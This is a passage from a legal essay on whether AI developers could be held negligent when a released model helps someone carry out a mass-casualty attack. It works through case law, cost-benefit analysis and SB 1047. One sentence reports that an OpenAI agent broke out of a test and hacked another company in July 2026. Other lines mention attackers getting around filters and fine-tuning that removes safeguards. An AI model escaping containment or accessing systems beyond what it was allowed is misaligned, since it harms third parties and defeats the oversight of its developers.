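*Roe* is consistent with *Hughes*, even though the kind of injury in *Roe* was foreseeable and only the route was unknown, because the two cases concern different elements of negligence. The workmen in *Hughes* had already been careless, so the odd way in which the lamp burned the boy did not excuse them. Dr Graham had not been careless, because he had taken a precaution that looked adequate against the danger he knew about. To rely on *Roe*, a developer would need to show that its safeguards looked adequate against every route to the harm that an expert would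 have considered at the time.

The developer in the hypothetical would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Nobody had warned Dr Graham about invisible cracks, but the developer's own testers had told it that they could not rule out the model giving a novice substantial help.

### When a small risk counts

The developer might answer that it knew of only a remote possibility of harm. The main authority on remote possibilities is the Privy Council's judgment in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), on appeal from New South Wales. In 1951 the engineers of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. It was extremely hard to ignite on open water, and the wharf's manager stopped the welding until he was assured it was safe to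 continue. Two days after the spill the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it, and the fire damaged both ships.

In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty*, the trial judge found that reasonable ship's officers would have regarded a fire as possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances, and concluded that it was not reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council disagreed and held the ship's charterer liable in negligence. Lord Reid explained that a person who knows or ought to know of a real risk must take steps to eliminate it unless he has a valid reason not to, such as considerable expense. He may ignore only "a mere possibility which would never influence the mind of a reasonable man".

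The owner of the wharf had sued over the same fire five years earlier and lost, because the trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. Lord Reid explained that the evidence differed because the wharf owner's manager had resumed the welding. Proving that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire would have risked showing that the manager should have foreseen it too, and contributory negligence was then a complete defence in New South Wales. Foreseeability depends on the evidence in each suit, so two courts could disagree about whether harm from releasing the same AI model was foreseeable.

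A developer that ran extra tests and installed filters would struggle to argue that the risk would never influence a reasonable person, since it had evidently influenced the developer. But the analogy with the oil is not exact, because furnace oil can certainly burn on water, though it rarely does, whereas nobody knew whether the model had the dangerous ability at all.

Uncertainty about whether a model has a dangerous capability should affect how large the risk seemed rather than whether it was foreseeable. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that its model would substantially help a novice carry out a mass-casualty attack, and that if it would, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack within a year. The chance of an attack made possible by the model is then 1 in 10,000. It would be the same if the developer were certain the model had the capability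 and put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000. A reasonable person has to take the risk equally seriously in both cases. Real developers rarely have figures like these, though, and a jury might well feel that an unconfirmed danger is less real than one that everybody accepts.

### Expert knowledge and the duty to test

Dr Graham escaped liability because ordinary competent anaesthetists shared his ignorance, but manufacturers are held to a higher standard. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Texas law to the case of Clarence Borel, who had installed asbestos insulation for 33 years and died of the resulting diseases. Judge Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert. It must keep up with scientific discoveries, and it must test its product rather than wait for others to discover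 the dangers. The extent of its research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved." None of the manufacturers had ever tested how their insulation affected the workers who used it.

One piece of evidence in *Borel* closely resembles a reassuring AI evaluation. In 1945 researchers examined insulation workers in naval shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis, and called the work relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually cannot diagnose asbestosis until ten to twenty years after first exposure. The survey could hardly have found the disease even if many of the workers were going to develop it. In a later study of 1,522 insulation workers, published in 1965, almost half showed signs of asbestosis.

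An evaluation that relies on a few days of bare prompts has the same weakness, and a developer held to an expert's standard should recognise this.

The court also referred to an earlier case about a polio vaccine that gave about one recipient in a million the disease. The judges in that case rejected the manufacturer's purely statistical argument that the risk was too small to matter. They required a warning because the possible injury was grave and patients were entitled to choose. This reasoning applies only partly to AI, since warning a model's users would not protect strangers whom a user later attacks.

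*Borel* has other limits as a precedent. The jury found most of the manufacturers negligent, but it also found Borel himself negligent, and the court affirmed the judgment on the basis of strict liability for failure to warn. Judge Wisdom did say that a manufacturer must use the same reasonable care to discover dangers under negligence and strict liability. The bigger difference is that the asbestos manufacturers neglected a danger that was well established in medical journals by the mid-1930s, whereas published research does not yet settle whether the developer's model could cause catastrophic harm.

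Manufacturers in an asbestos case in SCOCAL, a database of California Supreme Court decisions, pleaded a "state-of-the-art" defence, claiming that even people at the forefront of science could not have known of the danger when the products were sold. Because the defence depends on what anyone could have known, a developer could not rely on it merely because its own staff had not looked for the danger. It would have to show that the best available tests would not have revealed it.

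### Four states of evidence

How these rules apply to a developer depends largely on what evidence it had, or could have had, on the date of release.

If good tests indicated that the model lacked the ability, the developer's position is close to Dr Graham's. The developer would show that it had looked for the danger with the best methods then available, that the model had failed the tests by a wide margin, and that nothing in the literature suggested a method it had missed. The victims would attack the tests, much as critics attacked the 1945 shipyard survey. They might say that the testers gave the model poor tools, or that published research had already shown how to draw out more of its abilities. If those attacks failed, the developer would probably win. It should also win if researchers only discovered the method that revealed the ability after the release, because that discovery, like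 the 1951 textbook, would have come too late to warn it.

In the hypothetical, the tests were inconclusive. The victims would cite *The Wagon Mound* and say that the developer knew of a real risk of mass death and chose to run it. The developer would reply that no test had shown a danger, that no test can exclude every danger, and that if "not ruled out" were enough, deaths from every powerful model would be foreseeable. This reply has some force, but it mostly concerns how large the risk seemed. A model that had matched experts on every proxy task would look much more dangerous than one that had performed poorly in tests too small to be conclusive. In either case the harm was probably foreseeable, and the parties would then argue about whether the developer did enough given how likely and serious the harm seemed.

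A developer that ran no adequate test would say, perhaps truthfully, that it had no evidence of danger. *Borel* and the Restatement's comment about obtaining information are good answers to that defense, especially when other developers were already running such tests. Courts ask what the developer ought to have known as well as what it knew. Otherwise the easiest way to avoid liability would be not to look for risks, and Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating them even under this rule. If a proper test would have been inconclusive, a developer that skipped it should be treated as if it had run the test and got that result.

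Once tests have shown the capability, the developer can hardly deny that misuse was foreseeable. It could still argue that it reasonably expected its safeguards to stop attackers, or that the attacker used a capability quite different from the one found in testing. In response, the victims would point to the test reports and any published methods for getting around such safeguards. In many states, evidence that the developer consciously disregarded a known danger could also expose it to punitive damages.

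### Developers' own statements

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards intended mainly for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had reached that level of capability, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

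The sequence was faster for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model with restrictions two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities.

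A plaintiff would use these statements to prove knowledge. In American courts, a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant improved its safety measures after the injury, but that rule would not exclude a rating published before the release. Van der Merwe and colleagues also expect warnings from experts and acknowledgements by the companies to tend to make serious misuse foreseeable.

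The developer would present the same statements as evidence of care, arguing that it had noticed an uncertainty, told the public and added safeguards that a less careful company might have left out. A precautionary rating is also not an admission that the model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they had not established that their models were dangerous, and the defence would probably cite this if a plaintiff left it out when quoting them.

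These arguments can both be right, because they concern different questions. The company's statements about the risk show that it recognised the risk, which makes foreseeability very difficult to dispute. Its response to the risk is evidence of whether it took reasonable care. A developer that announces a danger and installs proportionate safeguards has a good argument that it did not breach its duty of care. The announcement helps it little if it releases the model with weak filters, as in the hypothetical.

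A developer would not necessarily reduce its risk of liability by staying silent about dangers it had not ruled out. Plaintiffs can usually obtain internal test results and emails before trial, and a developer held to an expert's standard of knowledge cannot claim it was unaware of what its competitors have announced about similar models.

If someone misused Astra in a cyberattack in late September, the court would start from the Critical designation, because it came before the release. The August statement would mainly show how early OpenAI had seen the problem. The designation concerns cyberattacks, so it would not by itself make a biological attack foreseeable.

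### A trial that both sides could use

The best public evidence on whether AI models help novices in a laboratory is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a physical laboratory, working alone on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were switched off.

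The researchers had chosen the main measure in advance: whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial was therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

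Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model they had not originally planned. They estimated that AI assistance multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

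A developer would emphasise the main result. It could add that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and that participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. It would argue that a reasonable firm reading these findings in 2026 would not have expected its model to turn a novice into a bioweapon maker.

The victims would say that a trial with nine successes can rule out little. They would point to the faster progress through the steps and note that the attacker had far more than eight weeks. If he had got past the developer's filters, a trial with the classifiers switched off would be a fair comparison. The 85.5 per cent figure is only the probability of some benefit, however small, so it does not meet the civil standard of proof, though the victims might quote it as if it did. At a ratio of 1.42, only about 30 per cent of successful users would have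 needed the model, which is too few to prove causation in any one case.

The trial is of limited use to either side. It tested models from mid-2025, so a developer that released a much more capable model in late 2026 could not treat it as a test of that model. Nobody could have consulted the trial before it was published in February 2026. It does show that a study of this kind is feasible. After February, a developer would have found it harder to say that nobody knew how to test novices in a laboratory, though the developer could still object that a trial of this length would delay a release by months.

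### Hindsight and disagreement among experts

Juries assess foreseeability already knowing that the catastrophe happened, which is a danger for developers. As Lord Justice Denning said in *Roe*, "It is so easy to be wise after the event." One tester's worried email may have been among hundreds of concerns, most of which came to nothing, but after an attack it would look like a clear warning.

To counter hindsight, courts tell jurors to consider only what a reasonable developer would have known before the release. Nobody can be sure how well jurors do this. Documents written before the release help more than instructions do, particularly if the developer recorded how likely it thought the harm was and why it proceeded. These records may hurt the developer, but they show the jury how the decision looked at the time. Hindsight is less of a problem in the hypothetical than in *Roe* because the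 tests had identified the danger before anyone was hurt.

Foreseeability does not require expert consensus. A developer could also argue that a reasonable firm could not have foreseen the risk because experts disagree about whether AI models add much to the danger of biological attack. But when qualified people disagree about a serious danger, a reasonable firm learns at least that it might be real. The 1951 textbook would have been enough to put hospitals on notice, and under *Borel*, a manufacturer may not wait until everyone agrees.

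The argument cannot cover every warning, because a single alarmed expert could then make any harm foreseeable. The warning needs some basis, such as test results or a plausible account of how the harm would happen. Justice Cady made a similar point in a separate opinion in *Thompson*. He agreed that the case should go back for trial but complained that nothing in the record explained how the wind could have moved the trampoline. Victims of a pathogen would likewise need an expert who could explain what the model might have contributed and why a competent tester would have thought of it before release.

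Even then the outcome is uncertain, because judges do not always use "foreseeable" to mean what a reasonable person would have recognised. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "nebulous and pliable" and note that judges sometimes deem an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable for it seems unfair. A judge who feared that one verdict could bankrupt a leading AI company might do the same. Under the Restatement, that judge would have to state the fear openly as a reason for limiting the duty of care, so an appeal court could at least review it.

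## What reasonable care requires when the risk cannot be measured

A developer does not have to eliminate every risk it foresees, just as people may drive even though they know they might hit someone. Victims must first show that a reasonable developer would have recognised the danger. They must then name something the developer should have done differently and persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have done it. That usually means comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In the hypothetical release, nobody knows how much harm the extra testing and stronger safeguards would have prevented.

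### The Hand formula

The best-known way to make this comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines, the barge drifted free, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in it below the waterline. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak in time to pump out the water. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He wrote that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is negligent if

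B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, and the owner had to bear part of the loss.

Lawyers and economists now usually apply the formula to one precaution at a time, with P standing for the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of harm. An example from Ramakrishnan shows how this works, although he uses it to make a point about incentives. A developer faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe. A $10 million safety regime would cut the probability from 2 to 1 per cent, a $50 million regime would cut it to 0.5 per cent, and a $200 million regime to 0.1 per cent. Moving from the $50 million regime to the $200 million one costs another $150 million and removes 0.4 percentage points of risk, which is worth $800 million. A developer that stopped at $50 million would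 therefore be negligent under the formula.

### How far courts and juries use it

Jurors rarely hear of the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The instruction does not mention probabilities or costs.

Judges refer to the formula more often, in appeals and in cases they try without a jury, but they mostly use it as a guide to which facts matter. Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that attempts to quantify the factors were illusory. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), Judge Richard Posner, the formula's best-known advocate, admitted that the parties rarely give a jury the information it would need to do the calculation. He expected juries to keep making rough judgments for many years.

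California juries receive a more explicit test in some product cases. If the court treats the model as a product and the victims show that its design was a substantial factor in their injuries, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how grave and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost. Ramakrishnan thinks these questions suit AI models poorly, because developers do not design much of a model's behaviour and discover it only after training. In a negligence case, the jury can ask directly whether the developer tested enough.

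The jury in the hypothetical would therefore probably never see a formula with B, P and L, but the lawyers would still argue about all three. The judge could also use them to decide whether any reasonable jury could find a breach.

### The hypothetical in figures

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the four weeks of testing and the stronger safeguards would have cost $200 million in total, and that the attack would kill 10,000 people. At $10 million per death, which is roughly what US agencies assume when they estimate the benefits of a regulation, the loss is $100 billion. The precautions break even if they reduce the probability of the attack by

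$200 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.002, or 1 in 500

| Reduction in probability | Expected benefit | Result under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Negligent to omit the precautions |
| 1 in 500 | $200 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | Not negligent |

Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of 1,000, which is the gap between the top and bottom rows. To estimate the reduction, each has to multiply three uncertain quantities: the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, the chance that someone tries to use it and would succeed, and the chance that the precautions would stop that person. If the experts differ by a factor of ten on each quantity, their estimates can differ by that much.

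The value of a precaution is also limited by the total risk it could remove. If the total chance of an attack made possible by the model were 1 in 10,000, as in the last section's illustration, even perfect precautions would be worth only $10 million, and the developer could reasonably refuse to spend $200 million on them. But the size of the loss is uncertain too. If the pathogen might kill a million people, removing the same 1 in 10,000 chance would be worth $1 billion.

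### What a court can do with such a range

A judge might keep both experts' figures from the jury. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to exclude expert opinions that lack a reliable basis, and many states have similar rules. Excluding the figures would not necessarily end the case, because juries regularly decide that a driver or a hotel was careless without hearing how probable the harm was.

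If the figures do reach the jury, the victims have to prove that the developer was more likely than not careless. They do not have to prove that the odds of an attack are more likely to be 1 in 100 than 1 in 100,000, though the developer might argue that they do. A reasonable developer has to choose its precautions while those odds are still uncertain.

One way to handle the uncertainty is to average the estimates. If the developer should have given them equal weight, the average reduction is about 1 in 200 and the precautions are worth about $500 million. The lower estimate hardly affects the average, so the precautions are still worth $200 million as long as the higher estimate has about a one in five chance of being right.

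The developer might instead propose the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, about 1 in 3,000, which would make the precautions worth only $32 million. The ordinary average is the right one for an expected loss, but it lets whoever offers the highest estimate strongly influence the result. A plaintiff could make almost any release appear negligent by proposing a high enough probability and imagining a large enough catastrophe. A court should therefore want some reason to take the higher estimate seriously, such as the model's strong performance on proxy tasks or a warning from the developer's own staff.

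The jury could also start from the break-even point and ask whether the developer had good grounds at the time for thinking that the precautions would achieve less than a 1 in 500 reduction. This is easier than estimating the reduction. A developer that never considered the question would have trouble showing that it had such grounds.

The less a precaution costs, the less it has to reduce the probability of an attack to be worthwhile. An outside review costing $2 million would be worthwhile if it reduced that probability by only 1 in 50,000. The victims may therefore do better to argue that the developer omitted a cheap precaution than an expensive one, provided they can show that it would have prevented the attack.

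### Benefits to outsiders

So far, B has included only the developer's own costs. But a delay or a stricter filter also affects hospitals, researchers and others who would have used the model. Ramakrishnan argues that the law should take account of the benefits these users would lose, and that negligence can do so because the jury asks whether the developer's decision was justified. A rule that made the developer pay for every harm would not take account of those benefits.

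His main concern is that developers pay for harm but do not collect all the value they create. A developer liable whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses might make its model refuse far more questions than it should. Benefits can also include safety. Publishing a model with strong hacking abilities might help some criminals but help defenders more, by letting them find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

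Suppose the four-week delay in the hypothetical would also have cost outsiders $300 million in lost benefits. B then rises to $500 million, and the break-even reduction in risk rises to 1 in 200. That is almost exactly the average of the two experts' estimates, so a case that had favoured the victims is now evenly balanced.

The victims would reply that only the benefits lost to the precaution should count against it. A filter on questions about pathogens does not stop a doctor from using the model to diagnose a rare disease, and a four-week delay only postpones most of the model's benefits. The developer's lost profits should not all count as a cost to society either, because some of its customers would have bought a rival's model instead. The lost benefits may also be as hard to measure as the risk, and the developer has most of the evidence about them.

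Fairness is another objection, since the people who die in an attack may have gained nothing from the model. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the parties. He considers it plausible that the total harm prevented and benefits provided matter far more when the risk is a biological catastrophe. This view supports counting benefits to outsiders, but it equally supports demanding very strong precautions.

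Judges can also protect outsiders by limiting the duty of care. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to prevent workers from infecting their households with COVID-19, partly because of the consequences such a duty would have for the community. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many AI misuse claims early in litigation for similar reasons, though he rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse. He concedes that courts might strike the wrong balance.

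### Precautions the victims could name

The victims can allege that the developer should have taken several precautions, and each raises different evidence.

- More testing. Plaintiffs already make this complaint. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. The developer in the hypothetical could add that even the eight-week laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive, so four more weeks might have settled nothing.
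- Outside evaluation. This can be cheap, and outsiders may notice what staff miss, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety argument did. Aviation regulators already audit the records that makers of aircraft software must keep. But as Ramakrishnan points out, AI evaluators depend on developers for access to models, and many once worked for them and may still own their shares. The developer could argue that such a review would have told it little.
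- Staged access, in which vetted users receive the model first. In 2026 Anthropic gave a powerful model to organisations including custodians of critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely, and OpenAI began asking users to verify their identity for some high-risk cybersecurity work. Victims could cite these examples to show that staged access is feasible. It suits cyber risks better than biological ones, because early access lets defenders repair software but does not make anyone immune to a pathogen. It would, however, keep the model from an anonymous novice for a while.
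- Stronger filters. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that the best-protected models take longer and more sophisticated attacks to break for certain malicious requests. Victims could use this to show that better filters existed. But the institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested, which would help the developer argue that a determined attacker would have succeeded anyway. If the developer publishes the weights, filters count for little, since users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.
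- Delay. Waiting does not make a model safer by itself, so the victims would have to say how the developer should have used the time. Their argument is weaker if equally capable models were already available.
- No release. This claim is the easiest to connect to the attack, but it asks the jury to condemn the whole product.

The victims can plead several of these together. In the hypothetical, stronger filters are probably their best choice. The developer had already decided it needed filters, so the dispute would be about how good they should have been.

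### Whether the release itself can be careless

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, argues that negligence cannot cover the decision to release a model. By Ramakrishnan's account of his view, courts ask only whether a defendant carried out an activity carefully, not whether it should have done so at all. Weil concludes that if current science cannot predict or prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution.

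Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk may be careless, whatever economists call the decision. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there.

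Neither case makes this an easy claim. A frontier model is useful to most of the people who use it, unlike a drug that nobody should take. The woman in *Bolton* lost because balls had so rarely been hit out of the cricket ground that the House of Lords thought a reasonable club could ignore the danger. But Lord Reid also said that courts should not consider how difficult it would be to remove a substantial risk. On that view, a developer could not excuse such a risk by pointing to the $200 million.

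American judges may also dismiss such claims before trial. The comments to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* allow a court to consider a no-duty rule when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be less protective of AI developers than of drivers, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but not the release of a potentially dangerous AI system. He found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that admitted it could not control a dangerous model and released it anyway would risk punitive damages.

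### What a documented safety argument proves

A developer would rely heavily on its own records to show that it took reasonable precautions. A written safety argument can set out what the developer tested, which further precautions it considered and why it rejected them. If the developer had estimated before release that better filters would stop few additional attackers, a jury could weigh that estimate along with the lawyers' later explanations. In *Raine*, OpenAI relies on its testing and its published safety scorecard.

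Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that good records of how a company governs its risks can have this effect. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear operators also answer to inspectors who can check whether their records are true.

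A safety argument does not settle breach, because the developer usually chooses its own threshold. Even if the argument convincingly showed that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 1,000, the jury could still decide that a reasonable company would not accept that chance. The victims could also attack its assumptions, for instance that attackers would be no more skilled than the company's red team. Kierans and colleagues themselves warn against relying on paperwork. They describe a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that people followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

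Ramakrishnan notes that the records may also help victims prove causation and what the company knew. In *Raine*, the family alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test. An email proving such a decision would badly damage an otherwise careful safety argument.

Jurors may punish a company for weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk. In experiments with mock jurors published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that a company's analysis of costs and risks did not protect it and could increase the punitive damages. A memo saying that 10,000 possible deaths did not justify spending $200 million would look terrible after an attack, even if the arithmetic had been sound. A developer is still better off with a well-reasoned record, because without one it must convince the jury that it weighed a danger of mass death but wrote nothing down.

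### Common practice and *The T.J. Hooper*

The developer in the hypothetical might also argue that it followed industry practice. Like several companies in 2025, it responded to inconclusive tests by adding safeguards and releasing its model.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the leading authority on this argument. In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal up the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The captains' private sets were broken, and only one tug company supplied its boats with radios.

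The tugs' owner was liable anyway. Judge Hand, who wrote *Carroll Towing* fifteen years later, acknowledged that reasonable care is usually the care common in a trade. But he added that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts must decide what the law requires. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

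Kierans and colleagues explain the result in *The T.J. Hooper* by comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. Judge Hand did not do that calculation, but he noted that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Victims could most easily use the case against a developer that had omitted a similar precaution, such as a well-tested filter it could have bought cheaply. The case would be harder to use against a developer that had omitted four weeks of testing with an uncertain result.

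Industry practice remains useful evidence for both sides. A developer that did less than its competitors would struggle to explain why, and if even one competitor had used a stronger safeguard, the others could hardly say it was impossible. A developer that matched its competitors has a respectable defence, but the jury may ask whether they all tested too little because they feared losing customers to less cautious rivals. The developer in the hypothetical would also have to show that its filters were as good as its competitors', not just that it had filters.

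### A professional standard

Some scholars would give industry practice more weight. Doctors and lawyers generally meet their duty of care if they follow an established practice in their profession, even if a jury thinks it unwise. If a profession has several schools of thought, following one of them is enough. Choi suggests that this customary standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care. Chinmayi Sharma also models liability on medical malpractice in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), and proposes licensing AI engineers.

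Choi favors a customary standard mainly because AI practices are changing quickly and experts disagree about them. He points out that even the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, acknowledges in its risk framework a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks. A jury that had to choose the single reasonable method might choose badly and discourage developers from trying other promising ones. Under a customary standard, experts would have to testify about what developers actually do, so the public would learn more about their practices. Developers would still be liable for using obviously unacceptable methods.

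In the hypothetical, the choice of standard could decide the case if most developers would have released the model after similar tests and with similar filters. Under the ordinary standard, the victims could cite *The T.J. Hooper* and argue that the whole industry was careless. Under a professional standard, they would probably lose unless they could show that the industry's practice was obviously unacceptable or that the developer had not followed it.

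The medical analogy is weak here. Patients choose their doctors and can discuss the risks of treatment, but the victims of a pathogen never agreed to the risk. Medicine also has thousands of practitioners and long experience of which treatments work, while a handful of competing companies could set the customs of frontier AI in a few years. If they all stopped testing for biological risks, a standard based on professional custom might excuse them.

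Courts have occasionally overruled professional custom even in medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye specialists had not tested a patient in her early thirties for glaucoma because the disease affects only about 1 in 25,000 people under 40, and the profession did not routinely test people of that age. The Washington Supreme Court, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, held the specialists negligent because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The decision was controversial and few courts have followed it, but victims of an AI catastrophe would want a similar ruling that an easy precaution against a rare disaster is compulsory even if experts do not usually take it.

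A professional standard would also make victims more dependent on expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan warns that plaintiffs may struggle to find independent ones, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, own shares in them or need their cooperation. Without an expert witness, victims might lose no matter how careless the developer had been.

### Proof from a malfunction

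Ramakrishnan proposes a behavioural malfunction doctrine to make breach easier to prove. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, could take her case to the jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could find for the plaintiff but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

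The idea extends a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He did not have to show what the workers had done wrong, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless. Ramakrishnan argues that extreme misbehaviour by a model similarly suggests that the developer either missed a serious problem or knew about it and released the model anyway. The plaintiff would still have to prove injury and causation.

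Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions: behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that violates society's clear expectations of safety, and behaviour that contradicts the developer's specific intentions. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, which would count as a malfunction under any of these definitions.

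The hypothetical is harder because a model that helps a user with a failed laboratory procedure may be doing what biologists want. The victims' best argument would be that the developer had built filters to stop this kind of help and the filters failed. But if only the developer's actual intentions counted, a company that never prohibited help with pathogens would escape the doctrine. Ramakrishnan avoids this by also counting the intentions a careful developer would have had. The victims would then have to prove what a careful developer would have intended, which restores much of the burden the doctrine is supposed to remove.

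It is harder to infer carelessness from a model's misbehavior than from a barrel falling out of a window, because most people have a fair idea of why barrels fall, but nobody knows how often careful developers' models misbehave. If every filter has weaknesses, the fact that an attacker got past one does not show that its developer was careless. The inference is stronger when a model does something terrible without provocation than when a skilled user has spent weeks tricking it.

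Critics could also say that the doctrine would leave the public knowing less about how developers behave. Plaintiffs who must prove carelessness search a company's emails and test reports, and what they find can prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan accepts that the objection has force, but thinks it wrong to burden people who probably have good claims in order to inform everybody else. He also expects plaintiffs to keep searching, because evidence of serious misconduct can increase their damages. In the hypothetical, the victims would need the developer's test reports and chat logs anyway to prove that the model had made a difference.

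## The conduct standards in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, both prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or very large damage. The two legislatures tried to set a standard before any catastrophe instead of leaving it to a jury afterwards. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and New York repealed its ban in March 2026. A defendant in a negligence suit might now argue that lawmakers considered the standard and rejected it.

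### Which models and harms SB 1047 covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models", whose training used more than 10^26 computational operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model also became its developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

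The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
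- other grave harms of comparable severity

It left "mass casualties" undefined.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources. Calvin, who worked for an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, says in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this exclusion was narrower than it sounds. If a model pieced together obscure virology papers to help someone release a bioweapon, the resulting harm would still have counted. In a negligence suit, the developer would use the public availability of the information to contest factual causation, whereas under SB 1047 it could have argued that no critical harm had occurred.

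### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance". In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody could foresee every harm.

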